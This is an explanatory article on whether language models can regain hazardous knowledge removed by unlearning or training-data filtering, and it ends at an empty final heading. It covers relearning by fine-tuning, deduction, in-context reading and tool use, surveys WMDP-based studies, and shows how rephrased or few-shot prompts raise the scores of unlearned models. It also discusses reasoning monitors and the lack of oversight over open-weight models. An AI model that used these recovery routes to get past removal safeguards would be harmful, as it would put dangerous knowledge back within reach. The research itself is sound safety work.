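# Can AI Systems Reconstruct Hazardous Knowledge That Was Removed From Them?

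## How knowledge is removed from a model and how it can return

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, from which it learns many facts, including some that could help a person do serious harm. Much of this hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, the virology behind a vaccine overlaps with the virology behind a weapon. Knowledge removal is any attempt to make a model lack certain knowledge. Developers can leave documents or passages on a topic out of the training data so that the model never learns them, which is called data filtering. They can also use unlearning, which means training a finished model further to erase or suppress something it has already learned.

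Developers usually train models to decline dangerous requests, but people keep finding ways around that training, known as jailbreaks. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning is a sturdier defense, because a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge it does not have. However, a capable model can find out things it does not know by reasoning, reading what a user gives it and, with the right software, searching the web and running code.

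### How a fact gets into a model

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. To track how a model learns individual facts, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, added passages about invented subjects, such as a fictional government of Mars, to the training text of partly trained versions of an open model called OLMo. After every training step, they measured the probability the model assigned to the correct ending of a test sentence. The probability jumped just after each encounter with the passage, then fell as training continued on other text. On this account, a model acquires a fact when many small gains add up faster than the model forgets them.

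Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company named Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and controlled how often each appeared. Multiple-choice accuracy was around chance for facts that never appeared and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of appearances. Knowledge learned in one language barely carried over to another. In a small English–Arabic model, a mention in the other language counted as about 0.9% of a mention in the language of the question, and in a larger model it counted as 5.9%.

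*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) is sceptical of unlearning because nobody can cleanly locate one piece of information in a model's weights and delete it like a row in a table. A developer can instead train a new model on data that leaves the information out, but this is very expensive and removes only particular documents. The model may still generalise to what they contained. For example, a model trained without a single copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce a recognisable Spiderman.

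### Refusal, suppression and absence

Researchers often test unlearning on TOFU, a harmless set of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. One of them, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, was born in Kuwait City. Three models might all fail to give that birthplace for different reasons. The first has learned to refuse questions about him, though the fact is intact in its weights. The second has undergone unlearning, which made the answer hard to elicit. The third was never trained on the fact.

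Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that turn the second model into the third. Write $D$ for the training data, $F$ for the forget set (the material the model should no longer know) and $\Theta_S$ for the model that results from training on data $S$. Training involves chance, so $\Theta_S$ is a random quantity with a distribution $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_S)$. A method that turns $\Theta_D$ into a new model $\Theta'$ achieves approximate unlearning if

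$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D \setminus F})\big) \le \tau,$$

where Dist is some chosen measure of distance and $\tau$ a tolerance. In words, the result should be nearly indistinguishable from a model that never trained on $F$. Most researchers use the word far more loosely, for methods that lower the probability of certain answers, scramble the model's internal processing of a topic, overwrite a fact with another, or teach the model to say that it does not know.

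Under the strict definition, the lowest score is not always the best one. A model that had never seen a word about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti would probably still guess that he was from Kuwait, because his surname means "the Kuwaiti". So a model that can no longer make that guess is further from real ignorance than one that can.

How suppression works in practice is clearest from CUT, the method that Li and colleagues published alongside their benchmark. It changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it processes text. Let $M_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $M_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the activations at one layer for a text $x$, before and after the change. Training then minimises

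$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}}(x_f) - (M_{\text{old}}(x_f) + c\,h)\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}}(x_r) - M_{\text{old}}(x_r)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $x_f$ is text from the forget set and $x_r$ is text from the retain set, which covers what the model should still know. The direction $h$ is the difference between the model's activations for "you are a novice" at a topic and "you are an expert" at it, while $c$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of each part. The first term pushes the model towards a novice's state on hazardous text, and the second limits changes on retain text. In Zephyr-7B, accuracy on hazard-related biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. General knowledge scores dropped by only 1.5 points, but performance on introductory virology fell sharply.

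Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the knowledge had really been removed, partly because simple classifiers trained on the activations could barely recover the answers. Later tests of unlearning methods suggest that the knowledge remains. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then asked about others that could not be guessed from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on these other facts. Since the retraining text did not contain those answers, they must still have been in the weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classifies most gradient-based methods as "behavioral suppression" and calls true forgetting an open challenge.

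### Four routes back

Retraining is the most direct way to restore removed knowledge. Anyone who can fine-tune a model (train it further on a small, chosen set of data) can use a page stating that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti comes from Kuwait City to teach it that fact, even if the model never had it. A model whose knowledge was only suppressed may need much less. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model unlearn ten of the TOFU authors, then tested whether it could name them from their place and date of birth. Fine-tuning on questions with the same wording about different authors brought the names back. Fine-tuning on other facts about the forgotten authors, including their birthplaces, was less effective, and in one setting it didn't restore the names at all. Similar sentence structure mattered more than a shared topic, so it is hard for a developer to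 tell in advance which training data is safe.

A model can deduce a removed fact from what it still knows, without any new text. Suppose a developer removes an author's birthplace, but the model still holds two other facts, invented for this example: the author and his sister were born in the same city, and she was born in Kuwait City. The model can combine them to recover the birthplace. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy example to explain why this is hard to prevent. In it, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if a developer erases "tiger" perfectly, the model keeps every concept needed to define it. Erasing "striped" as well would damage what the model knows about zebras. Deep unlearning, which removes a fact together with enough related facts to block the deduction, has to cause this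 kind of damage.

The third route is reading. A user pastes the author's biography into the prompt, the text that the model receives along with a request, and asks where he comes from. Language models can use information in the prompt without any further training, an ability known as in-context learning. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one and $x$ a question about the removed material, then Shumailov and colleagues describe the effect as

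$$M(x) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + x).$$

Even perfect removal does not stop a model from using hazardous material it is given, because a model that never saw the material in training can read it as well as any other. Researchers usually check for this by comparing a closed-book test, which the model answers from memory, with an open-book test, which supplies a passage containing the answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports both tests for models trained without texts related to biological threats, and the models did well on the open-book test.

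With tools, the user does not have to find the passage. An agent is a language model that works in steps and can use web search, databases or code. If asked for the author's birthplace, it can look the author up or write code to pull the answer from a table of biographies. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) named this tool-mediated recovery, but it does not always work. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that tool access lowered scores on forgotten material overall, along with a substantial loss of general usefulness, possibly because the altered weights conflicted with the search results.

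The importance of the last two routes for real hazards is also debatable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a good search tool could use it without the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. A model ignorant of a field might likewise search it less well, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

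Removed knowledge can return through retraining, deduction, reading or tool use, but only retraining changes the model's weights. A developer who tests only the knowledge stored in the weights will therefore miss the other three. The model can fail every question about a removed fact when tested on its own and still give that fact to a user later.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge by proxy

Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge would spread that knowledge, so researchers use proxy tests, made of harmless questions on which a model's score should track its hazardous knowledge. The best known is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues released in 2024. Experts wrote four-choice questions on material that is closely related to hazardous knowledge or is a step towards it, then removed anything sensitive. The first version of the paper reports 4,157 questions.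 *ICCU* (2026), a later unlearning paper, describes a set of 3,668, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

To check that the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence, but the withheld questions came from the same writing process and would share any flaw in the format.

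The multiple-choice format lets a model score above chance without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, about halfway between guessing and the 65.5% that Zephyr-7B reached before unlearning. They therefore built a subset of 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

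Low scores can also mislead, because a model may still have knowledge that the test fails to detect. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together. But Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that rewording the questions or adding five worked examples to the prompt could raise an unlearned model's accuracy more than tenfold. On a four-choice test, an increase that large requires a starting score below 10%, well under the 25% expected from guessing. A score that low seems more likely to come from trouble with the question format than from missing knowledge.

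WMDP is also a closed-book test. In the standard set-up, the model's answer is whichever of the four letters it assigns the highest probability, and it has no passage to read, no tools, and no chance to reason before answering. The score therefore provides very little evidence about any route to recovering the knowledge except retraining, and it measures the effect of retraining only if someone retrains the model and runs the test again.

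### Who can watch the model

Whether the routes matter in practice depends heavily on how a developer releases the model. Users of a closed model send their requests to the provider's computers and never hold the weights. The provider can screen inputs and outputs, including tool calls, which the model has to write as output. It can also ban a customer or withdraw a model. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters. Casper and colleagues note that its developer may ship it with filters, but users can switch them off, and nobody can centrally monitor or recall the copies. OpenAI reversed an update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluators found it excessively flattering. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

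Retraining is also cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though good training data might be harder to get. The other routes cost even less. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that whoever deploys a released model controls its prompts and tools, so the developer can influence the model only through the training done before release.

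Being able to restore removed knowledge easily can be useful for a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter dual-use material out of the training data, then connect the model to a database of that material only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. This works only if the provider controls what material the model can access.

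## Deducing a removed fact from the facts that remain

Deduction requires no information from outside the model, so a developer cannot prevent it by controlling the model's inputs or tools. It depends on which facts remain in the weights and how well the model can combine them. Researchers have mostly studied it with family trees, geography and Harry Potter, where the facts are harmless and it is fairly easy to list how each follows from others.

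### How many facts have to go

Let $K$ be the facts a model holds and $R$ a set of inference rules, such as "a father's wife is the mother of his children". The deductive closure $\Omega(K, R)$ contains everything that follows from those facts, however many times one applies the rules. A developer who removes a set of facts $U$ has deeply unlearned a target fact $k$ if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\ R).$$

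Superficial unlearning requires only the removal of the target fact $k$, even if the remaining facts imply it. A set $U$ of removed facts that achieves deep unlearning is minimal if restoring any one of those facts would make $k$ deducible again.

Suppose that a model holds six facts about an invented family, and a developer wants to remove the first:

1. Ada is Ben's mother.
2. Ben is Ada's child.
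3. Ada is Carl's wife.
4. Carl is Ben's father.
5. Dora is Ben's sister.
6. Ada is Dora's mother.

Suppose the model can apply three rules: a woman is the mother of her child, a father's wife is the mother of his children, and siblings have the same mother. The model can then deduce fact 1 from fact 2 alone, from facts 3 and 4, or from facts 5 and 6. To remove fact 1 and block all three deductions, the developer has to remove four of the six facts: fact 1 itself, fact 2, one of facts 3 and 4, and one of facts 5 and 6.

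It can also matter which fact the developer removes from each pair. Suppose the model also knows that Carl is Dora's father (fact 7). Removing facts 1, 2, 4 and 6 now fails, because the model can deduce from facts 3 and 7 that Ada is Dora's mother, then use fact 5 to deduce that Ada is also Ben's mother. Removing facts 1, 2, 3 and 5 still works, but only under these three rules. A model that also assumes that children of the same father are siblings can recover fact 5 from facts 4 and 7, then combine it with fact 6 to reach the target. That assumption is wrong for half-siblings, so the model would have a good guess rather than a proof, though that may be enough for a user.

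The researchers who proposed this definition in 2024 tested it on a synthetic dataset of family relationships and biographies. They trained four language models on the dataset, the largest with 8 billion parameters, then used four unlearning methods to remove 55 facts, one at a time. For more than half of the facts, their algorithm found 6 to 17 different minimal sets, and deeply unlearning a single fact could require removing more than ten facts.

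They scored each method on recall, the share of a minimal set that it removed, and on its accuracy for the facts it should have left alone. No method reached 80% on both with any of the models. One of the better methods, gradient ascent, trains a model to make the correct answer less likely. It could remove just the target fact with little loss of accuracy on other facts. But on Llama2-7b, where it did best, reaching 80% recall lowered that accuracy to 77%. Even at 80% recall, a model may still be able to deduce the target fact, since one leftover fact from a minimal set can be enough.

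These models are now long out of date. The scores also depended only on which facts remained, not on whether a model would combine them. A strict list of facts and rules is a simplification too, because a model's confidence varies from fact to fact. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) accounted for this uncertainty in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* and found that the usual tests tend to overestimate how well unlearning works.

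### Hints scattered through the training data

Data filtering has a similar weakness, because a developer can remove every passage that states a fact and still train the model on passages that hint at it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) tested whether a model can combine such hints. The researchers replaced the names of five well-known cities with random numbers, so that Paris, for example, became "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements giving the distance or direction between one of these cities and a known city at least 2,000 km away.

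No single statement identifies a city. One distance places it on a circle around the known city, a second usually narrows this to two points, and a third determines which one is correct. The training data did not include this calculation, and the researchers did not let the model reason in writing before it answered. When they asked which city a number stood for, the model still named the right one 56% of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuned copies. It could also answer a question that depended on the city's identity. When asked to pick a typical food of the hidden city from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct one a probability of 57%.

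Treutlein and colleagues call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the model draws a conclusion from many examples, and out-of-context because none of those examples is in the prompt when it answers. GPT-3.5 essentially failed the city task when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of training it on them, again without written reasoning. So the model had probably worked out the cities during training, rather than recalling individual distances and combining them when asked.

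The results on their other tasks were mixed. After training on single coin flips, the models rarely stated a coin's bias accurately, but the probabilities they gave distinguished a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time in 22 of 24 cases. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of unnamed arithmetic functions could write down most of the simple ones, such as $x + 14$, but struggled with more complex formulas. They did poorly, though better than chance, when the data mixed two functions and named neither. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both.

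How far this result applies to hazardous knowledge depends on what the model learned. In the comments on Treutlein and colleagues' online summary, one reader argued that a language model can already represent and discuss a function such as $x - 176$ before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning only has to connect a new label to it. GPT-3.5 presumably had a concept of Paris in the same way. A model trained on filtered data might lack the relevant concept and have to build it. Another reader replied that a model could build further patterns from those it learned this way, and eventually learn something quite unlike anything in its training data, but the experiment did not test this possibility.

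The researchers thought it unlikely that models of the time could deduce dangerous information this way. Their test problems were simple and the results were brittle. They had also made the training data specifically for the experiment, whereas real hints are scattered among huge numbers of irrelevant documents. They did expect the ability to improve with model size. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and today's models usually reason in writing before they answer, which the experiment did not allow. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to the limits of current models, but it showed that a model can sometimes learn a fact even when every statement of it is left out of the training data.

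### Indirect questions

More recent work tests unlearned models with questions that depend on the removed fact without stating it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark of such questions from general knowledge and the Harry Potter books. For example, if the removed fact is that a man named Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, the model has to name the continent where he held citizenship.

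This is a chain, in which one fact leads to the next. The benchmark has five other types. An elimination question requires the model to rule out alternatives until one is left, and a backwards question requires it to reason from a false consequence to a false premise. The rest apply a general rule to a case, carry a property over from one name of a thing to another, or look for what satisfies several conditions at once. For each type, Qian and colleagues calculated forget quality,

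$$\mathrm{FQ} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}.$$

At 100%, the model gets everything wrong. At zero, unlearning has had no effect, and a negative score means that the model has become better at the questions. They tested six unlearning methods on three models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters. These are some of the results for the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in per cent:

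| Method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| Negative preference optimization | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

Negative preference optimization treats the answers to be forgotten as examples of bad answers. The task-vector method measures how the weights change when a model learns the facts, then subtracts that change. Attention shifting makes the model pay less attention to important words in the forget set. The task-vector method was about twice as effective against direct questions and chains as against backwards questions and elimination, so a developer who tested only the first two types would overestimate it. But indirect questions do not always recover more than direct ones. Gradient ascent worked better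 against chains and backwards questions than against direct questions, and attention shifting worked far better against elimination than against direct questions.

These results are weaker evidence of deduction than they might seem. A model can name Louis Joseph's continent by using the supposedly forgotten fact as an unspoken step. If it answers correctly, the fact may have been in the weights all along, and unlearning may have blocked only the most direct way to retrieve it. The wording can also help, because an elimination question may supply both the candidates and the information that rules most of them out. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues raise a related objection to other tests, some of which add so much new information to the model that it is hard to tell whether the model had kept the knowledge or got it from the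 test.

Qian and colleagues also found that thorough forgetting could damage a model's general reasoning. On the general-knowledge facts, a method called PALU gave Llama a forget quality of 93.0% but halved its score on a separate set of difficult reasoning problems. Another method, RMU, kept 99.2% of the reasoning score but removed little of the target knowledge. None of the six methods could forget thoroughly, resist attempts at recovery and leave reasoning intact all at once.

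### Cutting the paths between facts

A developer could limit the damage by removing only the supporting facts that matter most. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method for choosing them. It represents what a model knows as a network, with people and things as points and facts as the links between them. A fact is deducible if a path of other facts supports it. For example, Ron and Ginny Weasley must be siblings if Arthur is the father of both.

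The method, called DUMIC, starts by asking the model for facts related to one end of the target and following them towards the other end. It also decodes names from the model's internal activations, which reveals connections that the model's answers leave out. A language model then checks whether the facts on each path really support the target, and the method discards any path containing a fact that the original model does not reliably know. Finally, it picks the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining path. If $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in a fact $t$, the method chooses the set $C$ that minimises

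$$\sum_{t \in C} u(t) \quad \text{such that } C \cap P \neq \varnothing \text{ for every supporting path } P.$$

This is a minimum cut, a standard problem in the mathematics of networks. In the family example, it would remove whichever of facts 3 and 4 was less firmly stored in the model, on the assumption that losing that fact would do less harm.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, using the 100 Harry Potter facts with the most supporting paths in each model. They compared it with removing only the targets and with removing the targets plus every supporting fact found. The results below are for negative preference optimization, one of five unlearning methods they used. The forgetting score is near 0 if the supporting facts are as strong as before unlearning and reaches 1 if every path contains a fact the model gets wrong.

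| Model and facts removed | Forgetting score | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, targets only | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.896 |
| Qwen, all supporting facts | 0.965 | 0.647 | 0.878 |
| Qwen, minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.882 |
| Gemma, targets only | 0.568 | 0.897 | 0.746 |
| Gemma, all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma, minimum cut | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.712 |

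When Gemma reached a perfect score, it could no longer answer any of the reasoning problems, and its answers about nearby facts had all changed, although its general knowledge score fell only slightly. The minimum cut avoided this damage but left many paths at least partly intact. Qwen did better. Removing only the targets was enough to weaken most of its paths, presumably because training against one family fact affects others, and the minimum cut brought its score close to that of removing everything.

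The method can only cut the paths it finds. In Gemma, it found 1,376 valid paths, while a search of a network built from the books found 2,794. The method also became less effective with more targets. In Qwen, the average forgetting score fell from 0.991 for 50 facts to 0.729 for 200, perhaps partly because the search missed more paths for the additional targets. The score measures how weak the supporting facts have become, so it is only indirect evidence of whether the model can still deduce the target.

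Harry Potter is also an easy case because very little of what a model does depends on knowing who Ron's father is. In science, the facts that support one result usually support many others, so removing enough facts to stop a model from deducing a single hazardous one could also remove a lot of useful knowledge.

### Could a model start from first principles?

Some critics think this makes knowledge removal hopeless against a capable enough model. People first discovered every piece of hazardous knowledge without being taught it, so a model with the same general knowledge and enough reasoning skill could presumably do the same. To keep $k$ out of $\Omega(K \setminus U, R)$, the developer would have to either expand $U$ to include general science or shrink $R$, which would make the model worse at reasoning. Either change would make the model much less useful.

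If the argument is right, knowledge removal should get less effective as models improve. In the family example, one added rule undid a successful removal, although the model gained no new facts. A commenter on *Connecting the Dots* expected written reasoning to have a similar effect, because a model that works through a problem at length has more chances to reinvent what its developer left out.

One reply is that nobody has shown a model deducing dangerous knowledge this way. Results on family facts do not show that a model can derive a hazardous procedure. Family relationships follow from a few short rules, and each step needs only one or two facts, whereas a practical procedure can involve many details that no simple rule connects. The lack of a demonstration does not prove that models cannot do it, especially as researchers have good reasons not to try. But the argument is only that some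 sufficiently good reasoner could succeed, and it gives no way to tell whether a particular model is one.

AI systems have begun to produce new scientific results, often with the help of search and code. This weakens another argument from sceptics, that rediscovery is a form of invention and language models are bad at invention. Invention is still harder than recall, because the model has to get every step right and recognise the correct answer when it reaches it. If a procedure had twenty independent details and a model could infer each with 90% reliability, it would get all twenty right only about 12% of the time. Someone able to test the result could correct the mistakes, but would need skill and equipment of their own.

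The most serious problem for the argument is that reasoning cannot replace evidence. A physicist can calculate how long a stone takes to fall from a tower using the tower's height and the strength of gravity, but someone first had to measure the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface. However intelligent a model is, it can't deduce which of two answers is true if both fit all the information it has. The hidden cities were recoverable because only one answer fit all the distances in the training data. One participant in the discussion of *Connecting the Dots* made this point about dangerous knowledge, noting that people learned some facts only through extensive experiments.

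This reply has limits too, because the people who made a discovery may have needed experiments that a computer simulation could now replace, at least in part. A measurement can also survive filtering because it appears in an ordinary textbook for an unrelated reason. So the first-principles argument probably holds for only some knowledge. Removal should work best on details that people could find only by experiment and that can't be inferred from the remaining data, and worst on conclusions that follow from standard theory.

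The same participant suggested leaving out whole subject areas instead of individual passages, and guessed that this would make some facts extremely hard for a model to learn. But weapons knowledge overlaps with general biology and chemistry, so the model would also lose a lot of legitimate science. The participant also suggested having a second, cheaper model read the first one's written reasoning and stop it if it starts working towards something dangerous. This would leave the first model's scientific knowledge intact, but it requires the written reasoning to reflect how the model actually reaches its answers. It also requires a provider that controls the model, so it would not protect an open-weight release.

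## A language model trained without biothreat texts

Users can supply missing facts that a model can't deduce from its remaining knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues predicted in 2024 that this would defeat even perfect knowledge removal. A year later, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch without texts related to biological threats, so they could test the prediction on models that had never learned most of the material.

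### Why perfect removal might not be enough

At best, unlearning makes a model behave as if it had never trained on the unwanted material, and even a model that never trained on it can learn it from a prompt. In an example from *UnUnlearning*, a user could restore the erased concept of a tiger by writing that a tiger is a big, striped cat. If this works on a model that never saw the material, it should also work on one that has only partly forgotten it.

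Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind concluded that developers would have to keep screening a model's inputs and outputs. They expected screening to have limits too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. Developers can also teach the model to refuse to discuss certain topics, but then they have to foresee every harmful use, and each refusal gives the user a hint about what is dangerous.

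Their paper presented an argument but no experiment, and a good experiment is expensive. Unlearning leaves doubt about whether the knowledge is gone, so a fair test compares a model that never had it with an otherwise identical model that did. That means training at least two models from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, had a $476,000 computing contract for this.

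### Filtering 410 million documents

To build the filter, O'Brien and colleagues started with the 24,453 scientific papers in WMDP's biology forget set. They had a language model list the technical terms in a large sample of these papers, then kept 6,178 that were fairly specific to the hazardous topics rather than to biology in general. A program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the web documents passed this stage and needed no further check.

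A document with two or more of the terms could go on to a second stage, where a small model, ModernBERT-Large, estimated how likely it was to contain hazard-related knowledge. The researchers had trained this classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. Some were scientific papers rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, so that the classifier would recognise the same knowledge in another form. In the researchers' simplified example, a sentence about the philosopher Albert Camus passes the keyword search. A reminder to cover your cough goes to the classifier because it mentions pathogens, and the classifier also keeps it.

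In tests, the keyword search flagged about 98% of the hazard-related documents, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The harmless share was probably much higher in the real training data, because hazard-related documents made up more than a third of the test set and are surely far rarer on the web. The whole filtering process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion came from a richer mixture with more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of questions with answers. The researchers concentrated on two filtered versions:

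- The strong filter dropped every document that the keyword search flagged, without asking the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the web documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of the documents in the final mixture.
- The weak filter treated the web documents in the same way but used the classifier on the final mixture, where it removed 4.96%.

The filtered models were trained on a small part of their data twice to reach 550 billion tokens. The training was otherwise the same, so any large difference between the models should come from the missing documents.

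### What the filtered models knew

The researchers tested the models on their two stricter versions of WMDP's biology questions, the reduced multiple-choice set and a version in which the model rates each answer separately. They also averaged the models' scores on four tests of general ability, which cover factual knowledge, everyday physics, reading and common sense. The table gives scores in per cent, including those for a much lighter filter that removed 0.94% of the web documents and 2.02% of the final mixture. Guessing gives 25% on the biology questions.

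| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Lightest filter | 38.0 | 29.4 | 55.8 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |

When the models had to rate each answer separately, those trained with either of the two main filters scored at about chance. When they saw all four choices together, the same models scored 9 or 10 points above chance. Some of that margin probably comes from skill at taking tests. On the 405 questions the researchers had set aside as guessable, the model with the strong filter still scored 49%, compared with 73% for the unfiltered model.

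The filter might have removed multiple-choice exercises along with the biology, which would have made the models worse at the format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and a filtered one extra practice on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents about other subjects. Both gained about two points on the biology questions and the gap between them stayed at about ten, which suggests that the filtered model had less knowledge of biology.

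The lightest filter removed less than 1% of the web documents, yet it achieved more than half of the strong filter's reduction when models rated answers separately. The strong filter removed nine times as many web documents. This suggests that a fairly small set of documents held much of the relevant knowledge and that the rest was spread thinly over many others.

Filtering barely changed the model's general ability, and the researchers found no overall loss outside biology. Nearly all of the apparent gain from the weak filter came from one test, which asks for the last word of a passage. Scores on this test also rose by 8 to 10 points after the multiple-choice practice, so it's too unstable to show that filtering improved the model. The researchers acknowledged that removing so much data could affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect, though a virologist would presumably notice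 the difference.

Even the unfiltered model was weak. It scored 52.8% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size, scored 72.4%. The filter therefore had only a modest amount of knowledge to keep out. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each document, would need more extensive filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarises some encouraging evidence from smaller models by Rathi and Radford (2026), who found that filtering reduced performance on the removed topic more as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters.

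The tests also did not check whether the filtered models could work out what was missing. The models chose answers without first reasoning in writing, and they had not been trained to follow instructions. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter.

### How well the ignorance survived retraining

Low scores at release matter little for an open-weight model if anyone can quickly raise them by retraining it. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens from the WMDP forget set. The test was demanding because the retraining papers came from the same collection as the exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues report that every model improved, but the filtered ones still did noticeably worse than the original unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, which developers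 had added after training, generally failed within a few hundred steps.

They also retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, but scores quickly recovered in models that had learned the biology and then been treated to suppress it. Text with no special connection to biological threats can hardly have taught them the answers, so the knowledge must have stayed in the weights, much as Deeb and Roger found with unlearned models.

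The filtered models' scores rose with retraining, so the publicity overstated the results. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025) quotes Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious, noting that 300 million tokens is not very many and that anyone able to retrain a model briefly could continue for thousands more steps at little extra cost.

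The researchers hoped that a lack of good data would be the main obstacle. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they contain only a fairly harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge. The researchers thought truly dangerous material might be much harder to collect, but they had no estimate of how much someone would need.

Later work suggests that developers can make retraining harder still. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with suppression during the original training. Between rounds of ordinary training on filtered text, they used gradient ascent to make their models worse at the unwanted subject, in this case medicine. They then measured how much medical text a model needed to predict unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model could. At one billion parameters, a suppressed model needed more than 20 times as much text as one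 trained on filtered text alone. Suppression slows relearning, but it would not obviously stop a model from using a medical paper that someone gives it.

O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar, with less success, by training their models on false biology. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers with errors in two versions, one meant to look plausible to a non-expert and the other close to nonsense. Adding these texts to the final training mixture did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' biology scores. Since false statements shouldn't teach correct facts, the researchers suspected that the texts had made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit weaknesses in the test.

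Filtering may also work only for certain kinds of behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. Retraining it to comply with harmful requests was only slightly harder than retraining an unfiltered model, and some prompts were more effective at getting it to comply. They suggested that a model needs precise information to answer a technical question, but not to be rude or agree to a bad request. Precise information may come from a small number of documents, so a developer may be able to remove it.

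Casper and colleagues also observed that, in the studies they reviewed, filtering seemed to have a lasting effect when it removed whole areas of science or engineering, but not when it removed only niche topics. This fits the deduction experiments with family trees and Harry Potter, in which a removed fact could often be deduced from the facts surrounding it.

### Giving the model the missing passage

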